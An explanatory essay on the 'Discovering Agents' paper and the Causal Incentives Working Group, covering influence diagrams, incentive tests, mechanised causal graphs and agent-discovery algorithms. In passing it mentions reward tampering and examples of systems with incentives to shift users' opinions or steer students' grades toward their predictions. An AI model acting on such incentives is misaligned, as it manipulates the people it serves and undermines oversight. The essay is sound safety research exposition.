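# The causal definition of agents in "Discovering Agents" and the research group behind it

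## The research group and its causal diagrams of incentives

In the everyday sense, an agent is something that acts for a reason, such as a person, a firm or a mouse looking for cheese. AI safety researchers care about agents because a system that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous, and because it is often hard to tell whether a piece of software pursues a goal at all. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a formal definition in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper came out as a preprint in August 2022 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

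"Discovering Agents" has six authors, four of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other two at Oxford and Imperial College London. The paper's definition of an agent builds on older work about incentives, in which the researchers draw a diagram of a decision and use it to work out what the decision-maker has reason to learn and to influence.

### The working group

Much of that work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Ryan Carey (2024) traces the idea to conversations with Tom Everitt of DeepMind in 2019 about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models. They talked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Carey was then a fellow. According to the institute, the two founded the group in late 2020 with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto.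 The group's first papers dealt with incentives, games between several agents, and reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that produces its reward.

The Causal Incentives Working Group describes itself as a collection of researchers. It is not a DeepMind team, since most of its listed members work elsewhere. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a conference tutorial, lists thirteen members: two at Google DeepMind, five at Oxford, and the rest at Imperial, New York University, King's College London, Barcelona and University College London. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) also lists thirteen, including two from DeepMind, plus an empty place marked "You". The group invites anyone working on a related topic to its meetings.

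Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describe causal incentives as a long-running stream of research within their team and say that much of it is done with outside members of the group. The stream is still active, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report a proof that generally competent agents must learn models of the world, and methods for evaluating how goal-directed language models are. They don't mention the working group, though, and no membership list later than May 2024 seems to be public, so the group's present size is uncertain.

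### From causal models to influence diagrams

The group's usual teaching example is a lawn. Rain and a sprinkler both affect how green the grass is. A structural causal model writes this down as a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and some random noise. For the grass,

$$G = f^G(R, S, \varepsilon^G),$$

where $R$ is rain, $S$ is the sprinkler and $\varepsilon^G$ stands for everything the modeller left out, such as the soil. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here $R \to G \leftarrow S$. The arrows may not form a loop.

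The model is causal because it supports interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, by replacing its equation with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. Pearl's notation for switching the sprinkler on is $\mathrm{do}(S = \text{on})$. This differs from seeing the sprinkler on. If the sprinkler starts by itself on dry days, then seeing it run is evidence that there has been no rain, but switching it on by hand is not. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another equation, for instance one that runs the sprinkler only at night.

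Now suppose a man, Mr Jones, controls the sprinkler. The modeller removes the equation for $S$ and lets him choose its value. The result is a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with three kinds of variable. The sprinkler is a decision (drawn as a square), the greenness of the grass is a utility (a diamond), which Mr Jones wants as high as possible, and the weather is a chance variable (a circle), which no one chooses. Unlike other arrows, an arrow into a decision shows information that Mr Jones has when he decides. If he reads the weather forecast first, an arrow runs from the forecast to the sprinkler.

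A policy fills the gap by mapping what Mr Jones observes (plus some noise, in case he wants to randomise) to what he does. Once he has picked a policy, the diagram is an ordinary structural causal model again. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

### Four incentives

Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them instead to predict what a machine-learning system will do after training on some objective. It covers only diagrams with a single decision $D$, which are enough for supervised learning and also for some longer tasks, if the choice of a whole policy is treated as the decision.

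Whether an incentive exists depends on the equations as well as the arrows, but someone assessing a system in advance often knows only the arrows. The group therefore looks for tests that use the graph alone. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with those arrows has it. A graphical test is sound if it rules out only incentives that the graph doesn't admit, and complete if it rules out all of them. When a test with both properties rules out an incentive, no system with that graph can have it, but an incentive that the test doesn't rule out may still be absent from the system being assessed.

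The oldest of the four concepts is value of information. A variable $X$ has it if the best attainable expected utility is higher when the decision-maker can observe $X$ than when they can't. (The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't itself affect.) To test for it, add an arrow from $X$ to $D$ if there isn't one, and check whether

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

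where $U^D$ is the utility downstream of the decision and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is the set of things observed. The symbol $\perp$ means that no path in the graph can carry information from $X$ to the utility, given the variables on the right of the bar. A variable in that set blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there; a head-to-head meeting blocks the path unless it, or something downstream of it, is in the set. If every path is blocked, $X$ is worthless as information. For Mr Jones the forecast passes, because a path runs from forecast back to weather and on to grass. Whether the newspaper arrived this morning fails.

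Earlier researchers had shown that this test is sound. Completeness was harder to prove, because the utility can depend on $X$ even when $X$ isn't worth knowing, for example when the best action is the same whatever the value of $X$. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which observing $X$ raises the attainable utility.

A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on $X$ would change the action taken, with the policy itself held fixed. The test is to delete the arrows into $D$ from useless observations, which leaves the minimal reduction of the graph, and then look for a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from $X$ to $D$. Mr Jones's watering responds to the forecast and, through it, to the weather. Designers often want this kind of incentive, for example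 on a shutdown button.

A variable $X$ has value of control if the decision-maker would gain from choosing the equation for $X$ as well as their own policy. The graph admits value of control for $X$ exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, and even the forecast, to make it more accurate.

He can't control the weather, of course, and the fourth concept takes account of that. An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence $X$ as a means to utility, and it exists only where the decision can influence $X$ in the first place. The definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ took that value while the decision affected everything else in the usual way. There is an instrumental control incentive on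 $X$, given the observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

for some $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a plain-language series for the group, offer a more intuitive reading. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and another that acts in all other ways. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there.

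The graphical test is whether there is a directed path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$. Without one, either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to $U$. In the first case, a different decision doesn't change $X$, so $X_d = X$ and the substitution has no effect. In the second case, $X$ may change, but no utility variable depends on it. Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ under every policy, so the two expectations are equal. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to build, for any graph that contains the path, a model in which the expectations differ.

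Side effects don't create instrumental control incentives. If Mr Jones's watering raises the groundwater but the groundwater doesn't help the grass, he has no such incentive on the groundwater, however reliably he changes it. The later, journal-length version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, for variables that an agent will affect whether it means to or not.

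### Predicting students' grades

The main worked example in the 2021 paper is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model is given each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this invented population, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of education, and education determines the university grade. Gender influences none of these. The diagram has the chain race → high school → education → grade, plus arrows from high school and gender to the predicted grade, and from both the actual and predicted grades to accuracy.

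Take gender first. Its only arrow goes into the predicted grade, so once the prediction and the high school are given, no open path connects gender to accuracy. It is a useless observation, and its arrow drops out of the minimal reduction. The high school stays, because it carries information about education and so about the grade. Running all four tests on the five background variables gives the following ("yes" means that the graph admits the incentive):

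| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |

As the row for race shows, knowing a student's race would add nothing, since the model already sees the school, but the prediction still responds to race because race influences the school. This matters for counterfactual fairness, a standard under which a decision about a person is unfair if changing a sensitive attribute such as race, along with whatever follows from it, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An older graphical test flags both race and gender because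 both are upstream of the prediction, but it shows only that unfairness is possible. The new test shows that the setup can reward unfairness by race but not by gender.

The suggested repair is to hide the high school from the model. This removes the response incentive on race, but race now has value of information. If the model could infer race some other way, such as through an unexpected correlation with another input, it would gain by using it.

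The last column is empty because the prediction influences nothing except accuracy. This would change if the university used predicted grades to sort students into classes. The graph would then have an arrow from predicted grade to education, and it would admit an instrumental control incentive on both education and the grade itself, because the model could score well by influencing students' education so that their grades matched its predictions.

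### Where the diagram comes from

A single arrow can thus reverse a test's result, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known. They partly defend this by arguing that these relationships often follow from how someone designed the agent and its objective. They also note that the tests give only yes-or-no answers, so they can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that a fixed diagram is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

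The labels are a harder problem than the arrows, because all four tests start from a graph in which someone has already marked one variable as the decision and others as utilities, and the theory has no procedure for checking those labels. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, DeepMind's announcement of the later paper, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how we know when such a diagram is an accurate model of a training setup. In the paper itself, Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that the resulting errors can carry over into the safety analysis.

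If the lawn's sprinkler runs on a timer that nobody adjusts, a modeller who draws it as a decision, with the grass as its utility, will find an instrumental control incentive that nobody has. It is worse to make the opposite mistake and draw Mr Jones's watering as a chance variable, a mere habit, because the diagram then contains no decision and the tests can't find any incentives. With a system that recommends posts, the worry is that it will shift people's opinions to win more clicks, and the same mistake would mean the tests found no incentive to do so.

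## The definition of an agent and its borderline cases

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, Mr Jones and a timer might water a lawn at exactly the same hours, so watching the sprinkler wouldn't reveal which of them controls it. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs little water, Mr Jones would water less, provided he knew about the change, while the timer would keep to the same schedule.

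The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. A firm, for example, charges a certain price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something else. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it isn't there in order to stop the water, and it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

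### Mechanism variables

An ordinary causal graph can't express this test. The arrow from sprinkler to grass shows only that watering affects the grass, and the policy doesn't appear in the graph. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a mechanised causal graph, which adds a mechanism variable $\tilde V$ for each ordinary (object-level) variable $V$. The mechanism variable represents the rule linking $V$ to its direct causes. The grass's mechanism variable is how the grass responds to water, and the sprinkler's is Mr Jones's watering policy. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. An arrow from the grass's mechanism to the policy means that changing how the grass responds to water would change the policy, with everything else held fixed. These arrows may form loops, as when two players each choose a policy in response to the other's.

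The extra nodes are older than the paper. The statistician Philip Dawid drew them in 2002 as "parameter variables" and acknowledged that there might be links between them, but didn't pursue this. Hammond, Fox and colleagues added the arrows in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In their example, a worker is hard-working with probability $p$, and both the worker and a firm's hiring system may choose their decision rules based on $p$, so arrows run from the mechanism for temperament to both decision rules. Their graphs label the decisions and utilities from the start. Kenton and colleagues, who drew on this work before its publication, remove the labels and try to recover them from the arrows.

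Arrows between mechanisms violate a common assumption in causal inference, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The standard example of this assumption is altitude and temperature. Towns lie higher in some countries than in others, but the same physical law relates altitude to temperature everywhere. Policies do not stay fixed in this way. Mr Jones's policy, for example, depends on his grass.

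There are also two kinds of intervention, one for each layer of nodes. Laying a new kind of grass is an intervention on a mechanism, and Mr Jones can adapt to it. Painting the grass green one afternoon while he is out is an intervention on the object-level variable. It sets the greenness on that occasion without changing any rule, including his. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, because the first happens before the agents settle on their policies and the second after.

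In a system that learns by repetition, a mechanism intervention changes every round, so the learner can adjust, while an object-level intervention changes a single round after learning has settled. Kenton and colleagues use repetition to derive a mechanised graph for a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. They draw two rounds, in which the policy for the second depends on the choice and the payout in the first. Then they drop the first round's choice and payout, which leaves a direct arrow from the first round's payout rule to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds gives a single graph in which the policy responds to the payout rule.

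### The mouse and its cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it aimed for only with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its new position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. Going right can succeed in two ways, by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

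$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$. Going right now succeeds with probability $0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The policy $\tilde D$ changed with the cheese's distribution $\tilde U$, so the graph gets an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese in its original place and makes the floor so slippery that $p = 0.25$, the policy also reverses, so the graph gets an arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$.

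Smaller changes may not alter the mouse's policy. The probability of success on the right exceeds one half by $2(p - \tfrac12)(q - \tfrac12)$, so the policy flips only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. If $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still the better choice, with a 0.55 probability of success, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the mouse didn't adapt.

Both arrows end at the policy, but the mouse wants only the cheese for its own sake, and its position is a means to that. To separate ends from means, Kenton and colleagues "cut" variables, which means changing a variable's mechanism so that it no longer depends on its direct causes, and letting any agent know. They call an arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ a terminal edge if it passes two tests:

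1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when the variables that $W$ directly affects have been cut off from it.
2. $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ when the variables that $V$ directly affects have been cut off from it.

The arrow from the cheese's distribution to the policy passes both tests, so it is terminal. In the first test, there is nothing to cut because the utility $U$ affects nothing further, and the mouse still changes direction when the cheese moves. The second test cuts the position off from the choice, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. Both choices then give the same chance of cheese, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.

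The edge from the iciness to the policy is not terminal, because if the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, making the floor more slippery no longer changes its policy. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is neither.

The second test excludes responses that serve no purpose. Suppose a marble replaces the mouse, and the cheese is heavy enough to tilt the board. Moving the cheese left makes the marble set off left, which passes the first test. But the marble would set off downhill even if its direction had no effect on where it ended up, so the arrow isn't terminal, and the marble's direction isn't a decision.

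### Thermostats, trained policies and reflexes

The rock isn't an agent because nothing about it changes when the pipe does. A thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

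"Discovering Agents" treats reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the same way. After training, the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are usually frozen, so it won't adjust if its actions start to have different effects. It would behave differently if it were retrained in the changed environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, "in general", the learned policy (the trained system). They admit that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

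One critic of the paper thinks it strains the word "agent" to apply it to a thermostat together with the history of its design. Most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and this combination is at best an object spread out over years. A less loaded word, such as "consequentialist", would have avoided this problem.

Ryan Carey raised two biological cases in a comment on the post where Kenton and colleagues presented the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that joins a fight is acting on some inner representation of wanting its queen to survive. If it is, he asked, how accurate must its beliefs about the battle be for that to count? He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that humans would have a different reflex if they had evolved in a different world, so the reflex reflects a decision by evolution. The ant's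 behaviour does too, and both inherit their agency from evolution much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers.

This makes inherited agency very common. A plug that a plumber cut to fit a pipe has it, because the plumber would have cut a wider plug for a wider pipe. A rock of the same shape that washed into the pipe by chance doesn't. Everitt seems to have wanted a narrower category as well, and proposed calling systems "proper agents" if they are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

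Later in the group's plain-language series, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's ranking of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts and how well it then performs. The reflex would then get a low score instead of a disputed classification as an agent.

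The same critic objects to the assumption that a policy stays fixed during an episode. Reflective agents, including people, can change their whole way of making decisions in response to a single event, and others can anticipate this. The graph would then need arrows from object-level variables to mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure rejects any graph that has them. A modeller can often avoid this by treating the event as an observation the agent makes. Someone who turns back at a blocked road is then following one policy that covers blocked roads. But with enough observations, almost any change of mind becomes part of a fixed policy, and it gets harder to say what would count as adapting.

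### Systems that adapt when told

That difficulty matters most for a case that Kenton and colleagues don't discuss, a system with frozen weights that behaves differently once someone tells it about a change. Suppose a language model runs the heating and receives a message that the heater now cools. It may well reverse its commands without retraining. One can apply the definition in two ways. If the message counts as an observation, the model follows a single rule that covers all messages, and training fixed that rule, so the model alone isn't an agent. If the message counts only as the way the model learns of a change to the heater's mechanism, the model's policy is whatever it does afterwards. That policy has adapted to the change, so the model is an agent on its own.

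The second reading seems more consistent, because Kenton and colleagues apply it to people. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. This reading also fits later work. Richens and Everitt study agents that receive a description of the change as an input and must cope without retraining, and MacDermott and colleagues put language models on the top rung of Dennett's ladder, partly because they can learn from a prompt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) lets each agent respond only to the interventions visible to it, so a modeller can represent a message that reaches one system but not another.

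A drawback of this reading is that a thermostat with a switch for "heat" and "cool" also adapts when told, at least to this one change. A model that acts on every message will reverse its commands even when the message is false and the heater is working normally. An experimenter would have to vary the heater and the message separately to find out what such a system responds to.

### Rival definitions

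In Dennett's account, whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer. To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the stance is worth taking when it predicts well. Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to this account or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett. Under their definition, whether a system is an agent depends on what it would do if its circumstances changed.

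Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already made the intentional stance formal in another way. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the behaviour observed, averaged over all the devices or goals under consideration. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

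$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions and $M_d$ its probability under the device descriptions. Simpler descriptions can get more weight to begin with. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, comparing four possible goals with about $10^{14}$ possible device rules. Some paths came out as more agent-like and others as more device-like.

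A thermostat is a borderline case under this account, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The account differs more sharply from the causal definition on trained networks. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues say that it strongly invites the intentional stance, since "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Under the causal definition, the frozen network isn't an agent, because it would presumably keep playing for the larger territory even if the rules changed so that the smaller one won.

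Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the compression approach. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, its policy is already so short that describing it by a goal saves nothing. Second, the approach is based only on what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal system like the rock for an agent. The first objection seems right. The second is less convincing for the rock, because "does nothing" is also a very short device description, but it does apply to a complicated mechanism that is optimal by luck. The advantage of Orseau and colleagues' approach is that it only requires observing a system, whereas the causal definition requires experiments on the system or good reasons to predict their results.

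Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from the optimising system, which contains both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised. Roughly, it is a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states, like a team of people together with the house they are building. A room with a working thermostat would seem to fit. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part of the system is the agent. Flint also says that one can redirect the system towards a different target, but Kenton and colleagues don't see how this property would pick out the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Their own tests pick out a specific variable, which for the mouse is its choice of direction.

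### What an adaptable system must have learned

The definition concerns only an agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. Two later theorems link behaviour to internal workings, but both assume much more than the definition requires.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays below some bound $\delta$ under a large set of changes to its environment. The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable without reference to the others (for instance by fixing it or shifting it by a constant), and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its policies for all these changes together determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences its utility. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model grow in proportion to $\delta$, and with no regret the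 model is exact.

The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose that acting beats not acting by an amount $a$ under one change, and falls short by $b$ under another. If the first change occurs with probability $\lambda$ and the second otherwise, the best choice switches where $\lambda a = (1 - \lambda) b$, so the value of $\lambda$ at that point gives the ratio of $b$ to $a$. Enough such measurements determine the model's arrows and probabilities. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

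The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding finely tuned ones, and requires that the best policy depend on the environment. It also covers only unmediated tasks, in which the decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment. Predicting a label is unmediated, but the mouse's task isn't, because the mouse's choice changes its position. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to mediated tasks. Even then, it wouldn't show that every agent has a causal model, because a mouse that responds to one change in the cheese meets the definition even if it doesn't cope well with all the others.

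Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions that change the environment, and vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that its rules don't change over time, and that the agent sees the state in full. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal the agent must succeed with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ (the chance that an action in one state leads to another) with

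$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To estimate a transition's probability $P$, the agent is offered a choice between two incompatible subgoals, and its choice indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. When $P = 0.5$, a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals yields an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with half the best possible success rate must handle 101 subgoals for the same accuracy.

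Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. The mouse appears to be such an agent, since it makes only one move.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

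According to Richens and colleagues, an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. An agent that knows how the state changes from one moment to the next can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. To handle interventions on those variables, it needs to know that too. They caution that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. It also requires less of them, because the proof needs only goals made up of two different subgoals.

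## The algorithms for finding agents and whether they can be run

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure. Algorithm 1 uses experimental results to draw a mechanised causal graph. Algorithm 2 converts that graph into a game graph, an influence diagram for any number of agents in which each agent's decisions and utilities share a colour specific to that agent. Algorithm 3 converts a game graph into a mechanised causal graph and needs no experiments.

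### From experiments to a game graph

Algorithm 1 starts from a list of variables, already sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms, and the probability distributions that result from intervening on them. It tests whether $W$ directly influences $V$ by holding every other variable fixed, changing $W$, and checking whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it does under any setting of the other variables, the algorithm adds an arrow $W \to V$ to the graph. The influence must be direct because $W$ can't affect $V$ through variables that are held fixed. This test works even when arrows form loops, as they may among mechanisms.

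The algorithm then checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If the graph fails either check, the algorithm returns an error. Otherwise, it applies the two cutting tests for terminal edges to each arrow between two mechanisms. These are the tests that separated the mouse's interest in cheese from its interest in ice.

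Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from these labels. It finds decisions and utilities by the same rule that identified the mouse's choice as a decision and its cheese as a utility, and treats every other variable as a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms. Suppose Mr Jones waters and fertilises his lawn, while his neighbour prunes her roses. Terminal edges run from the grass's mechanism to his two policies and from the roses' mechanism to hers. These form two separate groups, so the algorithm finds two agents. If there are no terminal edges, the result is an ordinary causal graph without agents.

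### From a game graph back to mechanisms

Algorithm 3 relies on s-reachability, a concept that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2003 to work out which policies in a game depend on which others. Roughly, a variable $V$ is s-reachable from a decision $D$ if someone choosing the policy for $D$ might need to know the rule that produces $V$. To test for it, add an imaginary extra cause $\hat V$ to $V$ and check whether information can flow from there to the agent's utilities downstream of $D$, given the decision and what the agent observes:

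$$\hat V \not\perp U^D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}.$$

Mr Jones needs to know how often it rains only if he has to set his sprinkler without knowing whether it has rained. If he can look outside first, "water only when it's dry" is as good a policy in a wet climate as in a dry one. In the graph, his observation of the rain blocks the path from the imaginary cause to the grass. How the grass responds to water matters in both cases.

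The algorithm draws an arrow from the mechanism of each s-reachable variable to the policy for $D$. The arrow is terminal if the variable is a utility of the agent that chooses $D$, and $D$ can affect it without going through another of that agent's utilities.

### What the theorems prove

The guarantees rest on five assumptions:

1. Draw a link from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group must then contain everything belonging to exactly one agent, including at least one decision and one utility.
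2. Agents maximise expected utility whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, and in every part of the game each responds optimally to the others' policies.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always chooses among them in the same fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule based on its direct causes, in such a way that the agents know about it.

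Theorem 1 states that if a system is a game satisfying these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its correct game graph. To show that the algorithms miss no decision, Kenton and colleagues construct an experiment on a path from a decision to one of its utilities. They make every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. The agent chooses 1, but switches to 0 when they reverse the rule for the utility, and this switch reveals the terminal edge.

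The proof that nothing else gets labelled as a decision is much less informative, because it only applies the fourth assumption. The theorem also starts from a game, in which the decisions and utilities already exist and the agents are assumed to maximise expected utility. It therefore proves that the algorithms recover agents of this kind, but not that whatever they find in some other system is an agent, or that the definition captures what people mean by agency.

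Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 still finds a decision. The model must include the utility, or a variable on the way to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change that variable's mechanism so that a different policy becomes optimal, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions there may be false positives. The paper gives no example, but a species' fur might be one. Fur gets thicker over the generations if the climate turns colder, and presumably wouldn't if it made no difference to survival, so it passes the tests for a decision. This is a false positive only if evolution doesn't count as an agent.

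Theorem 2 states that converting a game graph with Algorithm 3 and converting the result back with Algorithm 2 returns the original, under the same five assumptions. Theorem 3 covers the opposite round trip, but only for mechanised graphs that come from such a game and in which every mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. The marble on the tilting board shows why the terminal-edge condition is necessary. The marble's direction responds to the cheese through a non-terminal arrow, which a game graph cannot represent, so the arrow is missing after the round trip.

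### Two games that the algorithms get wrong

Kenton and colleagues consider most of their assumptions fairly harmless, but they report two cases where the first assumption fails. One is the assistance game, which models a robot helping a human whose goals it has to infer from the human's actions. The human and the robot each act twice, and all four actions affect one shared utility. Algorithm 1 produces what Kenton and colleagues believe is the right mechanised graph, but terminal edges run from the shared utility to all four policies, so Algorithm 2 gives everything the same colour and identifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

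This failure matters because a tool meant for AI safety should be able to tell the human from the machine. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help. It holds if the arrows among an agent's own policies form no loop. In the assistance game, the human's best way of signalling and the robot's best way of reading signals depend on each other. This loop would suggest that the supposed single agent is really two.

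The other failure involves an agent that can't affect its own utility directly. Suppose a tenant decides how well to look after a flat, which matters only to the landlord, and the landlord decides whether to renew the lease, which matters to both. The landlord can't inspect the flat but knows the tenant's habits. A tenant might well make a habit of being careful so that the landlord renews the lease. But Algorithm 1 holds the landlord's policy fixed while it tests the tenant's, so the tenant's care has no effect on the tenant's utility. The algorithms therefore identify the landlord as an agent but label the tenant's care and utility as chance variables.

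Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out agents that use their own policy to influence others' policies, and the researchers leave open which agents learn to do this. The assumptions therefore exclude a common behavior, since people do this whenever they look after their reputation.

### The cost of the experiments

With $n$ variables, there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs to test. If every variable has two values, the variables outside the pair have $2^{n-2}$ joint settings, and a difference might show up under only one of them. Exhaustive testing therefore takes up to

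$$n(n-1)\,2^{n-2}$$

comparisons. The mouse's world has six variables, counting mechanisms, which gives 480. Ten object-level variables with their ten mechanisms give about 100 million. The search stops as soon as it finds a difference, so the full cost arises only for pairs without an arrow, but in most graphs that is most pairs. Labelling the terminal edges takes further experiments.

Two values are also too few for most mechanisms. A two-valued variable with $k$ two-valued causes can follow $2^{2^k}$ different deterministic rules, which is 16 for two causes and 256 for three, and the fifth assumption requires all of them to be available. After each change to a mechanism, the experimenter also has to wait for the agents to adapt, which for a reinforcement learner could mean a new training run. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

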